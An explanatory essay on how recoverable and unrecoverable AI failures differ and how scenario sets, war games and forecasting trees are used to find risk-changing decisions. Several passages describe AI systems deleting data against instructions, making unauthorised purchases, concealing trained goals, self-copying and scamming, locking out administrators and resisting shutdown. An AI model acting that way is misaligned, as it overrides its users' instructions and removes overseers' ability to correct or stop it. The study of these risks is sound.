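# Catastrophic and recoverable AI failures, and how scenarios are used to find the decisions that change the risk

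## What separates a recoverable AI failure from an unrecoverable one

A catastrophic AI failure causes mass harm, or makes people lose control over AI systems, on a national or global scale. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Specialists still disagree about how likely such a failure is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that an international group of experts wrote for governments, some specialists consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Because there is so little direct experience to study, researchers rely heavily on scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold. They use them mainly to find the decisions that would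 make the worst outcomes more or less likely.

An AI failure is recoverable if people afterwards still have the means to stop the harm, repair the damage and change course, and unrecoverable if they no longer do. This definition applies whatever the cause, which may be an ordinary software fault or misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend.

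### How bad, and for how long

"Catastrophic" describes how bad the harm is, and "recoverable" describes how long it lasts, so a failure can be both, either one alone, or neither.

An AI failure's severity doesn't determine whether it is recoverable. A coding agent once wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case in which regaining control was simple, so the harm was limited and recoverable. If the agent had instead erased the only copy of a small town's historical archive, the loss would have been permanent, though few people outside the town would have noticed. A pandemic from a pathogen that an AI system helped to design could kill tens of millions and still be recoverable, because the survivors would have laboratories, governments and the power to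 switch the system off. Human extinction would be both the most severe harm and a permanent one.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of this grid, sorting dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. He classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as a global but endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover from it. He added that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups, and that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Recoverability in this sense applies to a society as a whole, not to the people who die.

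Bostrom's grid does not fully separate how severe a disaster is from whether it is permanent. It defines a "terminal" outcome as one that annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so permanence is already part of intensity. A later version, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), also extends scope through time, up to harms that affect all or almost all future generations. The grid works for identifying the worst outcomes, but it is less helpful for judging whether an enormous disaster is also permanent.

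### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom placed existential risks in the most severe category of risk. His 2002 definition covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition is nearly the same, but specifies that the extinction must be premature. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, because people could recover from them.

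Why put so much weight on permanence? Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger step between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater, because it also removes the rest of history. Bostrom put numbers on this. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, with lives of about a century, the future holds

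10⁹ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves an expected 100 million lives.

The arithmetic depends on the moral assumption that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count in full. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some respectable theories reject this. On a "person-affecting" view, roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, it is unclear how bad extinction would be. Views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may not support the arithmetic's conclusion either. But there is a more practical reason to care about permanence, which even someone who gives the distant future no weight can accept. Societies have mostly learned to manage dangers by trial and error, and as Ord notes, existential risks allow no second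 chances.

Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's requires anyone to die. Ord distinguishes three outcomes that could become permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. Bostrom's list includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates forever, or reaches the height of its technology in a hopelessly flawed way. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could produce such futures. People might go on living, perhaps comfortably, under systems that neither they nor any later generation could correct or remove, whether by voting, rebellion or redesign, so any flaws in the arrangement when it became permanent would persist.

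An unrecoverable failure is an existential catastrophe only if the future it fixes in place is far worse than what people could otherwise have had. Writers on AI risk sometimes skip this premise. Greaves allows that another kind of entity, including AI, could replace humans as the dominant species without catastrophe if it had the qualities that make human lives matter. Permanent loss of control is unrecoverable by definition, but whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do with their control, which people could no longer change.

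Greaves also points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody living through one can be sure of it. If a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI and looked certain to last, an observer shortly afterwards could not know that it was permanent, because there would always be some chance that it would collapse. In practice, then, calling a failure "unrecoverable" is a judgement about probabilities that people have to make without waiting for proof.

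### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent an unrecoverable failure. It can come long before the failure. If the only effective remedy takes three years to put in place and the harm will arrive in ten, the point of no return is the end of year seven, though there may be no sign of trouble for the next three years.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, applies this to AI. The date that matters, on this account, is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and Kokotajlo gives three examples of how that day could pass before any AI system holds political power:

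- A developer has a superhuman AI agent safely confined, but nobody knows how to align such systems, rival developers are about to build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them.
- Weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy. Capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods, and there is too much money at stake for politicians to slow things down.
- AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

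In each of these cases, people have lost the ability to coordinate, even though no AI system has seized anything. Ordinary monitoring of AI models would not necessarily detect that loss. Kokotajlo credits Ord with the same idea about climate change, where the effects lag so far behind the causes that the time to act can end well before the damage appears.

Influence over the future probably won't be lost on a single date. Kokotajlo concedes that it might decline over several years, or might already be declining, which would make any one date an approximation. A date is still useful for showing that the time to fix things can run out before anything terrible has happened.

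### Apollo Research's three grades of lost control

Stix and colleagues wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and misaligned goals. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The team wanted to replace that loose phrase with grades that a government could plan around.

The paper's taxonomy has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a failure affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. Interrupting the harm means keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already set off, such as a virus that keeps spreading after someone shuts down the model that designed it. The paper compares this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which does not include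 standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence is therefore narrower than unrecoverability, which also concerns repair.

To see where researchers' fears lie on these axes, the team read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that traced in detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome, either as a story or as a step-by-step argument. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. The team chose money as the common unit for comparing them, reasoning that a disaster usually costs more if it hurts more people or takes longer to stop. Studies of blackouts, pandemics and recessions give this some support. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough to price. For six of those, the team found a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, and they made rough calculations for the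 other six.

The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Because the range is so wide, the team converted them to a logarithmic score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale a loss of $30 billion scores 71, so all 12 scenarios sit in the top 30 points.

The authors call a failure that scores below 62, or about $1.4 billion, a Deviation, meaning it causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. They took the threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The deleted database and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, are both Deviations. None of the 12 scenarios scored this low, and the authors conclude that Deviations should not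 count as loss of control.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are cases of Bounded loss of control, in which the damage is great and containing it is difficult and expensive, but possible. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working. People take the machines offline while the system resists removal, and recovery is slow. The other four scenarios are cases of Strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, and all four end in human extinction.

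The graph has a serious weakness, which the authors disclose in a footnote. Few scenarios contain enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so the team used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show whether severe failures also tend to last longer. A short, devastating disaster and a slow, persistent one would appear at the same point if they cost the same. The authors think the two values are close enough for these 12 scenarios, which may be right, but the data cannot confirm it.

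They also admit that cost may be a poor measure of suffering, and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. They acknowledge that the boundaries between grades are inexact, and that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have given it too large a share of the final 12. They left out human disempowerment, the gradual loss of human influence, because its outcomes are too uncertain. As a result, the graph has no point for the case in which people survive under AI systems they can never remove, even though the wording of the Strict grade could include it.

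The playbook also introduces the idea of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and access to cause Bounded or Strict loss of control once a malfunction triggers it. The malfunction could be misalignment or a plain fault. People might create this state by giving capable systems broad permissions in sensitive places for the benefits, or an AI system might get around the limits on its access. A state of vulnerability is not a point of no return, because people can still act. The playbook recommends using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to prevent loss of control indefinitely.

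Stix and colleagues are pessimistic about how long that can last, and describe each deployment as a roll of the dice. If each of 100 deployments carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 37%. But they don't estimate the actual probability, and it could change over time. If safeguards improve quickly enough, the total risk can stay low however many deployments follow. Their argument that loss of control will eventually happen rests on the precautionary step of assuming it is coming because nobody can rule it out. That is a reasonable way to plan, but weak support for a prediction.

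### What governments and expert panels mean by loss of control

Official definitions differ on whether loss of control has to be permanent. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not require the loss to be irreversible, so read literally, it covers the deleted database. Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant this, since the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a still broader definition that includes an AI system merely acting against its instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, does not require permanence either. The test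 in its Q&A on the subject (2026) is whether a human operator can still prevent or constrain the undesired outcomes.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, was stricter, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left out an important case, a failure that people could reverse, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition explicitly includes that case by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It also concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine control. It treats the unreliability of present-day systems separately and mostly sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, keeps the older phrase about having no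 clear path back and also counts passively ceding control.

Three test cases bring out the differences:

| Definition | An agent deletes a database; its user easily regains control | People shut a system down after weeks, at enormous cost | Nobody can ever regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | Unclear | Yes |
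| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *2026 Singapore Consensus* | No | Unclear | Yes |

Two people can thus agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. The 2026 wording is useful because it covers both recoverable and unrecoverable cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme for emergency planning on that distinction. "Extremely costly" cases call for a plan to contain the system and recover, but a response plan is no use in "impossible" cases, so all the work has to be done beforehand. Gruetzemacher adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, but their outcome will be locked in indefinitely.

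### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, and people can later check a forecaster's probabilities against events. Bostrom was reporting forecasts when he wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%. A scenario describes one path by which something could happen, and it has no probability unless its author supplies one. Stix and colleagues supply none for theirs. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to examine, because a reader can ask at each step what would have to be true and who could have acted differently. It also makes the scenario less likely to come true as written, because every detail has to hold. Counting scenarios does not produce a forecast. Four of Apollo's 12 end in extinction because of what the researchers chose to write about and what was easy to price,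 so that share is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

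## How scenarios of advanced AI are built

Scenario planning grew out of two attempts to plan where forecasts were of little use. In the 1950s and 1960s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND Corporation, studied nuclear war. No two nuclear-armed powers had ever fought one, so there was no record for estimating how such a war might start or stop. Kahn instead wrote out possible sequences of events and asked what each side could do at every stage.

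In the early 1970s, managers at Royal Dutch Shell found it hard to take a break in the oil industry's growth seriously, because decades of data showed a steady trend. Pierre Wack wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, and used them to make the managers question their assumptions. The 1973 oil crisis then made the method famous in business. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces Shell's approach back to Kahn and describes it as the scenario method that academics discuss most.

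People planning for advanced AI have no past case of machines that outperform people at everything, and they are tempted to extend recent trends into a single forecast. They build scenarios in four main ways, starting from a list of uncertainties, from the present day, from an outcome they want, or from a group of people playing roles.

### Sets built from critical uncertainties

A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown. Researchers in AI governance often call such factors "strategic parameters". Common examples are how soon AI transforms the economy, how fast its capabilities grow after that, and how hard it is to align. Whether a parameter is fixed depends partly on who is planning. For example, officials in Washington can change an American ban on chip exports, but a ministry in London has to plan around it.

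The simplest method takes two parameters, gives each two extreme values, and combines them into a grid of four scenarios. Combining them matters because the effect of one parameter can depend on the other. Suppose very advanced AI could arrive in five years or in twenty, and alignment could be easy or hard. Considered alone, the later date looks safer because people would have longer to prepare. But if alignment is easy, the earlier date might be better because the benefits would come sooner.

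The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, used a larger version of the method in 2023. It worked quickly, because it wanted the results ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. With help from outside experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
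2. For each heading it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems improve gradually and only respond when a person calls on them. At the high end, they set their own goals and improve themselves.
3. Five headings with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other, removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, and had 13 left.
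4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.
5. The team turned the five into full narratives and brought back the intermediate values that the two-way split had left out.

A lot depends on the third step. There are 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different headings, and each pair appears in 8 of the 32 combinations. If the team decides that one pair can't go together, it rules out a quarter of the possible futures. This is a sensible way to remove nonsense, but a single mistaken judgement can also remove the future that later happens.

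The 2023 team also listed developments that it expected in nearly every future, and used them as the background for all five scenarios. The most capable models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at or near the front, existing harms such as disinformation would get worse, and more services would come to rely on machine learning.

### The UK's 2026 update

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) uses the same method but has six uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from the spread of AI use. It groups five new scenarios under three paths for AI capability by 2030. On the first path, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. On the second, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. On the third, progress takes off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

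The team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score for security means AI systems do what people intend and are hard to misuse.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
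| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, organisations use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and defences contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but anyone can download and alter powerful models, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Augmented Growth is an economic boom in which people still oversee most tasks. In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but there is mass unemployment. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has picked up goals in training and conceals them. Developers dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and by 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure.

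Only one scenario in the table has a capability score of 5, and its security score is 1. The set therefore contains no scenario in which AI advances very fast and stays under control. The 2023 set had one that came close, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", with 5 for capability and 4 for safety, but the 2026 team merged it with a more dangerous scenario and lowered the safety score. Very fast progress may lead to misalignment, but the table is not evidence that it does, because the team chose which scores to pair.

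GO-Science leaves the likelihood of each scenario outside its scope because it considers the uncertainty about AI too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. A more basic problem is that the real future could mix parts of several scenarios or move from one to another, so they are not separate possibilities whose chances add up to 100%. Leaving out probabilities matters when a policy works in four scenarios and fails badly in the fifth, because an official deciding whether to adopt it needs some idea of how likely the fifth is and has to get that from another source.

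The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it performs. Testing a regulation against a scenario that already assumed regulation worked would be circular. In 2023 the team followed the same rule and excluded all benign futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action. None of the five earlier scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation. Augmented Growth fills that gap, but it bends the rule because the UK is one of the Five Eyes countries, which agree on shared safety standards in that scenario.

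Officials test a proposed policy against each scenario by asking what would help it, what would make it fail, and who would gain or lose. They can then add shocks, such as the discovery that a safety test everyone trusts does not work. The health department adapted three of the scenarios in this way. It assumed high AI capability and dropped the two scenarios with slow AI progress, because it wanted to know how the health service would use advanced AI. This saved effort, but the exercise could not identify a health policy that would fail if AI progress stalled.

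This kind of test works well for finding the conditions under which a decision fails, but it is much less useful for judging whether the decision would change which future occurs, because the scenarios leave out the UK's own choices.

### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method for a set of scenarios it finished in April 2025, but wrote more of the possible choices into the stories. Its researchers began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were reasonably independent. They removed "upstream" factors, such as a global recession, which matter mainly through their effect on other factors. They also removed "downstream" ones, such as job losses, which mostly follow from what AI can do. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For instance, automated AI research means that AI agents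 can make the whole research process at least three times faster.

Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team published four rules that it used to discard some of them:

- If AI research is not automated, drop the cases in which alignment remains unsolved, because the danger from weaker systems is lower.
- If AI research is not automated, drop the cases with a full US–China arms race.
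- Without an international agreement, drop the cases in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the US is less than a year ahead of China.
- If powerful models are freely available, keep only the cases in which people misuse them on a large scale.

The four rules together leave 210 combinations. The researchers then reduced these to ten, mostly by grouping similar futures and judging which would be most useful to policymakers. They say that the rule on freely available models drops the harmless cases because misuse matters more for policy, and that such cases are not unlikely.

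The first rule is easier to dispute. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario follows the slowest path, where AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet it still includes rogue systems that gather resources and evade shutdown. The two teams disagree about how capable an AI system must be before its misalignment is dangerous, and each built its answer into the scenarios it considered, so anyone using only one set would be unlikely to notice the disagreement.

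Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls, and cheap, useful AI spreads | Criminals use open models for mass cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Tireless digital workers drive growth | A few firms become too powerful to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A treaty licenses advanced AI | Rivalry wears down a US–Chinese agreement |
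| Arms race | War over Taiwan | A tense balance between three blocs |
| Take-off | Machines govern, and people prosper | AI systems seize control for good |

Like GO-Science, the think tank considered giving likelihoods and decided against it. It wanted readers to examine the decisions leading to each ending, not argue about which ending was most probable. The second endings also help with the gap in the British set. Take-off can go well or badly in the think tank's scenarios, so readers can at least ask what made the difference.

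### Stories written forward and then branched

The other way to build a scenario is to start from today. Writers ask what each company, government and AI system would probably do in the next few months or year, then use the answer as the starting point for the following period. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) was an early example, and the Centre for Future Generations drew on it. *AI 2027*, the best-known example, follows a single story that splits into two endings.

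The Centre's team combined this method with its grid. After choosing its main storylines, it drafted each one year by year, using the same text for storylines that began the same way until an event separated them. It also derived numbers from the stories to make them easier to compare. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. Growth slows in both as electricity, chips and data become harder to get.

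Writing a scenario forward in time forces authors to deal with timing, which a grid can leave out. An author who has to put a date on a seemingly obvious answer, such as a treaty, may find that inspectors won't be able to verify it for another two years. The weakness of this method is that adding detail makes the whole story less likely. A story of ten steps, each 80% likely given those before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening.

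The fork between a scenario's endings is not always caused by a decision. In Plateau, a company trains an enormous model that disappoints in one ending and works in the other, although nobody has chosen differently. The Arms race fork does depend on a choice, since China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other. In Take-off, the endings differ in whether most advanced AI systems were ever aligned. That was settled earlier, in the part of the story that both endings share, when managers dismissed a small team's worry that the systems were only acting aligned. If any decision could have saved people, it was probably made there, but the story never shows what would have happened if the managers had listened.

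A branching story can therefore show the steps by which a choice might lead to an outcome. But it tests only the choices where its writers decided to branch, and leaves everything before the branch untested, however important it is.

### Working back from a future people want

Planners can also use what GO-Science calls backcasting, in which officials describe a future they want in 2030 and work back to the present, asking at each point what must already have happened. To turn these steps into a plan with dates, they sort them into those the UK controls, those it can influence, and those that would help in several different futures.

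The first Diplomacy ending shows what this involves, although it was written in chronological order. In 2031 the US, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. The treaty requires a way to stop AI systems hiding their aims, which researchers find in 2030. Their work depends on a method for detecting deception inside a model, discovered in 2029, and on money that governments pledged at a summit in 2028. The summit took place because in 2027 an AI agent copied itself onto rented servers and took about $140,000, mostly through scams, before anyone shut it down.

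A government could fund the research and press for the summit, but it can't order a scientific breakthrough or count on a rogue AI system that frightens everyone and does very little damage. Working backwards makes it easy to see where a scenario depends on this kind of luck. But this method can't show that the chosen route is the only one, or that taking every step would be enough.

In AI governance research, a "theory of victory" is an account of how the world could avoid an existential catastrophe, while a "threat model" is an account of how one could happen. By 2024 researchers had published far more threat models than theories of victory. The argument for developing more theories of victory is that it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many, although such a strategy could leave some threats unaddressed.

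A good theory of victory should be plausible, useful for deciding what to do, and lasting. The third condition is demanding because a constant yearly risk adds up over time, just as the risk from repeated deployments does. If the risk is instead 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total never exceeds about 18%. That is still alarming, so the starting level matters as well as the decline. A constant risk could also be tolerable if it were tiny, say one chance in many millions each year. A lasting route may be harder to reach, so it could make sense to take a temporary one first to gain time.

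### Role-playing exercises

The writer of a scenario decides how everyone in it behaves, whereas participants in a role-playing exercise make their own decisions and may do things the designers didn't expect. Military planners have long used war games for this reason, and by the 1960s were using them to study nuclear catastrophe.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as free-form role play and became more structured a year later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen, and their answers revealed twelve recurring patterns.

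Espionage was widespread, and the theft of AI models or training secrets was among the most common events. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country's government. Several teams tended to reach transformative AI at about the same time, so there was often no single winner, but when one bloc was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Interruptions to chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, which they rarely managed unless governments intervened, and even then players deceived one another.

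Some of this comes from the game's design, which puts players in a race. The game is also partly meant to make them more aware of catastrophic risk, so their racing is weak evidence that real governments would race. The facilitators reported the patterns from memory, without a count of how often each occurred. The players' behavior during the race is more informative, especially their failure to keep agreements that would have left them all better off. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, which further limited the games' realism.

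RAND has run much shorter exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which RAND ran four times with different participants, the players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack is under way and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set about a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons. In each turn, the group discusses its options and recommends a response.

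The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. The responses they wanted for a Chinese attack were incompatible with those they wanted for terrorists or a rogue AI system, so they badly needed to identify the source quickly. Many doubted that the government could do much against AI agents that had already spread so far. The players asked for specialists who can analyse an unfamiliar AI system within days, backup communications and infrastructure, and a worked-out plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down, all of which have to exist before the crisis.

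RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds.

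More runs make it easier to tell a common reaction from one group's quirk, but they aren't evidence that the crisis itself is likely, because the designers wrote the situation that every group receives. RAND prepares both turns in advance, so its exercises are poorly suited to showing what a first-turn decision would have changed. *Intelligence Rising* is better for that, because one team's move alters the situation that the others face. But two games soon differ in dozens of ways, so it is hard to say which move made the difference. RAND's fixed script makes its groups easier to compare, and the comparison mostly shows what officials would need to know and have ready before they could decide well.

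## How a scenario shows what a decision would change

To see what a decision would change, a planner has to compare two futures that are identical up to the decision and differ after it. A single scenario leaves nothing to compare, and when scenarios differ in five or six ways at once, it is hard to tell which effects come from the decision. The simplest approach is to estimate the probability of catastrophe in each future and subtract one from the other.

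### Putting numbers on a branch point

A branch point is a moment in a scenario at which a decision or event sends the story towards different outcomes. The people who face the decision usually don't know something important, such as whether their AI system is misaligned. Each possibility is a state of the world, and the risk of a choice is

risk of a choice = sum over all states of P(state) × P(unrecoverable failure, given that state and that choice)

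Suppose a company has built a very capable AI system, and its managers think there is a 0.3 probability that the system is secretly misaligned. If they use it now, the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 0.5 if it is misaligned and 0.02 if it isn't. Slowing down would give researchers time to find and fix the problem, which cuts the 0.5 to 0.1. But a less careful rival might overtake the company in the meantime, which adds 0.05 to the chance of an unrecoverable failure whether or not the system is misaligned.

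| Choice | Chance of failure if misaligned (probability 0.3) | Chance of failure if aligned (probability 0.7) | Risk of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 16.4% |
| Slow down | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 9.4% |

Slowing down lowers the risk by 7 percentage points for a company that is already in this position. If the probability of reaching this branch point is 0.4, slowing down lowers the total risk by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points. A choice with a large effect in an unlikely scenario can therefore matter less than one with a smaller effect that people will face in almost any future.

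The better choice depends much more on some numbers than on others, so two people who agree about nearly everything in a scenario can still want opposite decisions because of one number. Slowing down carries a risk of 4.4% before counting the rival, and it stops being the better choice once the rival adds more than 0.12. Someone who thinks the rival is that dangerous should want the company to go ahead, even if they share all the managers' worries about misalignment. If the rival adds only 0.05, slowing down is better only when the probability of misalignment is above 0.125. Someone who puts that probability at 0.05 gets a risk of 4.4% for going ahead and 7.4% for slowing down.

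The same calculation can also reveal other decisions that would change the risk. If the managers had a perfect test for misalignment, they could slow down only when the system failed it, and the risk would fall to 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 5.9%. If better training had halved the probability of misalignment before the managers had to choose, going ahead would carry a risk of 9.2%, about the same as slowing down in the original example.

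Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a figure like 0.5. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes, insurance underwriters separately assign a probability and a cost to each story, and decision-makers combine the results. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent makes sense, because someone who has spent weeks on a story is badly placed to judge how likely it is. But the underwriters have no record to work from either. *Dark Speculation* also identifies the harder problem that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible harms. Branch arithmetic in effect gives any state that nobody has imagined a probability of zero.

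The example also counts only unrecoverable failures. A real company or government would want to count the recoverable disasters on each branch too, and whatever people lose if a useful technology arrives later.

### Finding the events that would change a forecast

Branch arithmetic is useful once someone has identified a branch point. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the important events systematically, using what it calls conditional trees. A conditional tree connects an outcome to earlier events and gives the factor by which each event would raise or lower the outcome's probability. In a tree about catching a disease, for instance, vaccination might halve the chance of infection, and exposure might more than triple it.

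McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 people, with AI as a proximate cause. The work had four stages:

1. The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. They usually did this for three successive dates. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.
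2. Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise tests. One interviewee had worried about AI systems locking people out of control over their own lives. In the finished question, one of several ways to count as "yes" was for AI systems to keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
3. Eight superforecasters (seven with the official title and one with a comparable record) gave snap judgements, spending about a minute on each question. The researchers used these, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list.
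4. The same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each question that was left. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered a few of the questions each.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast of the outcome that matters. Call the event *c* and the final outcome *U*. Then

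VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When a forecast for a yes-or-no outcome moves from *p* to *q*,

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Take an event with a probability of 0.2, and suppose that the risk of extinction is 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The forecast before anyone knows the answer has to be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the event happens, the forecast moves from 10% to 30%, a divergence of 0.222 bits. If it doesn't happen, the forecast moves from 10% to 5%, which is only 0.024 bits. The value of information is therefore

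0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits.

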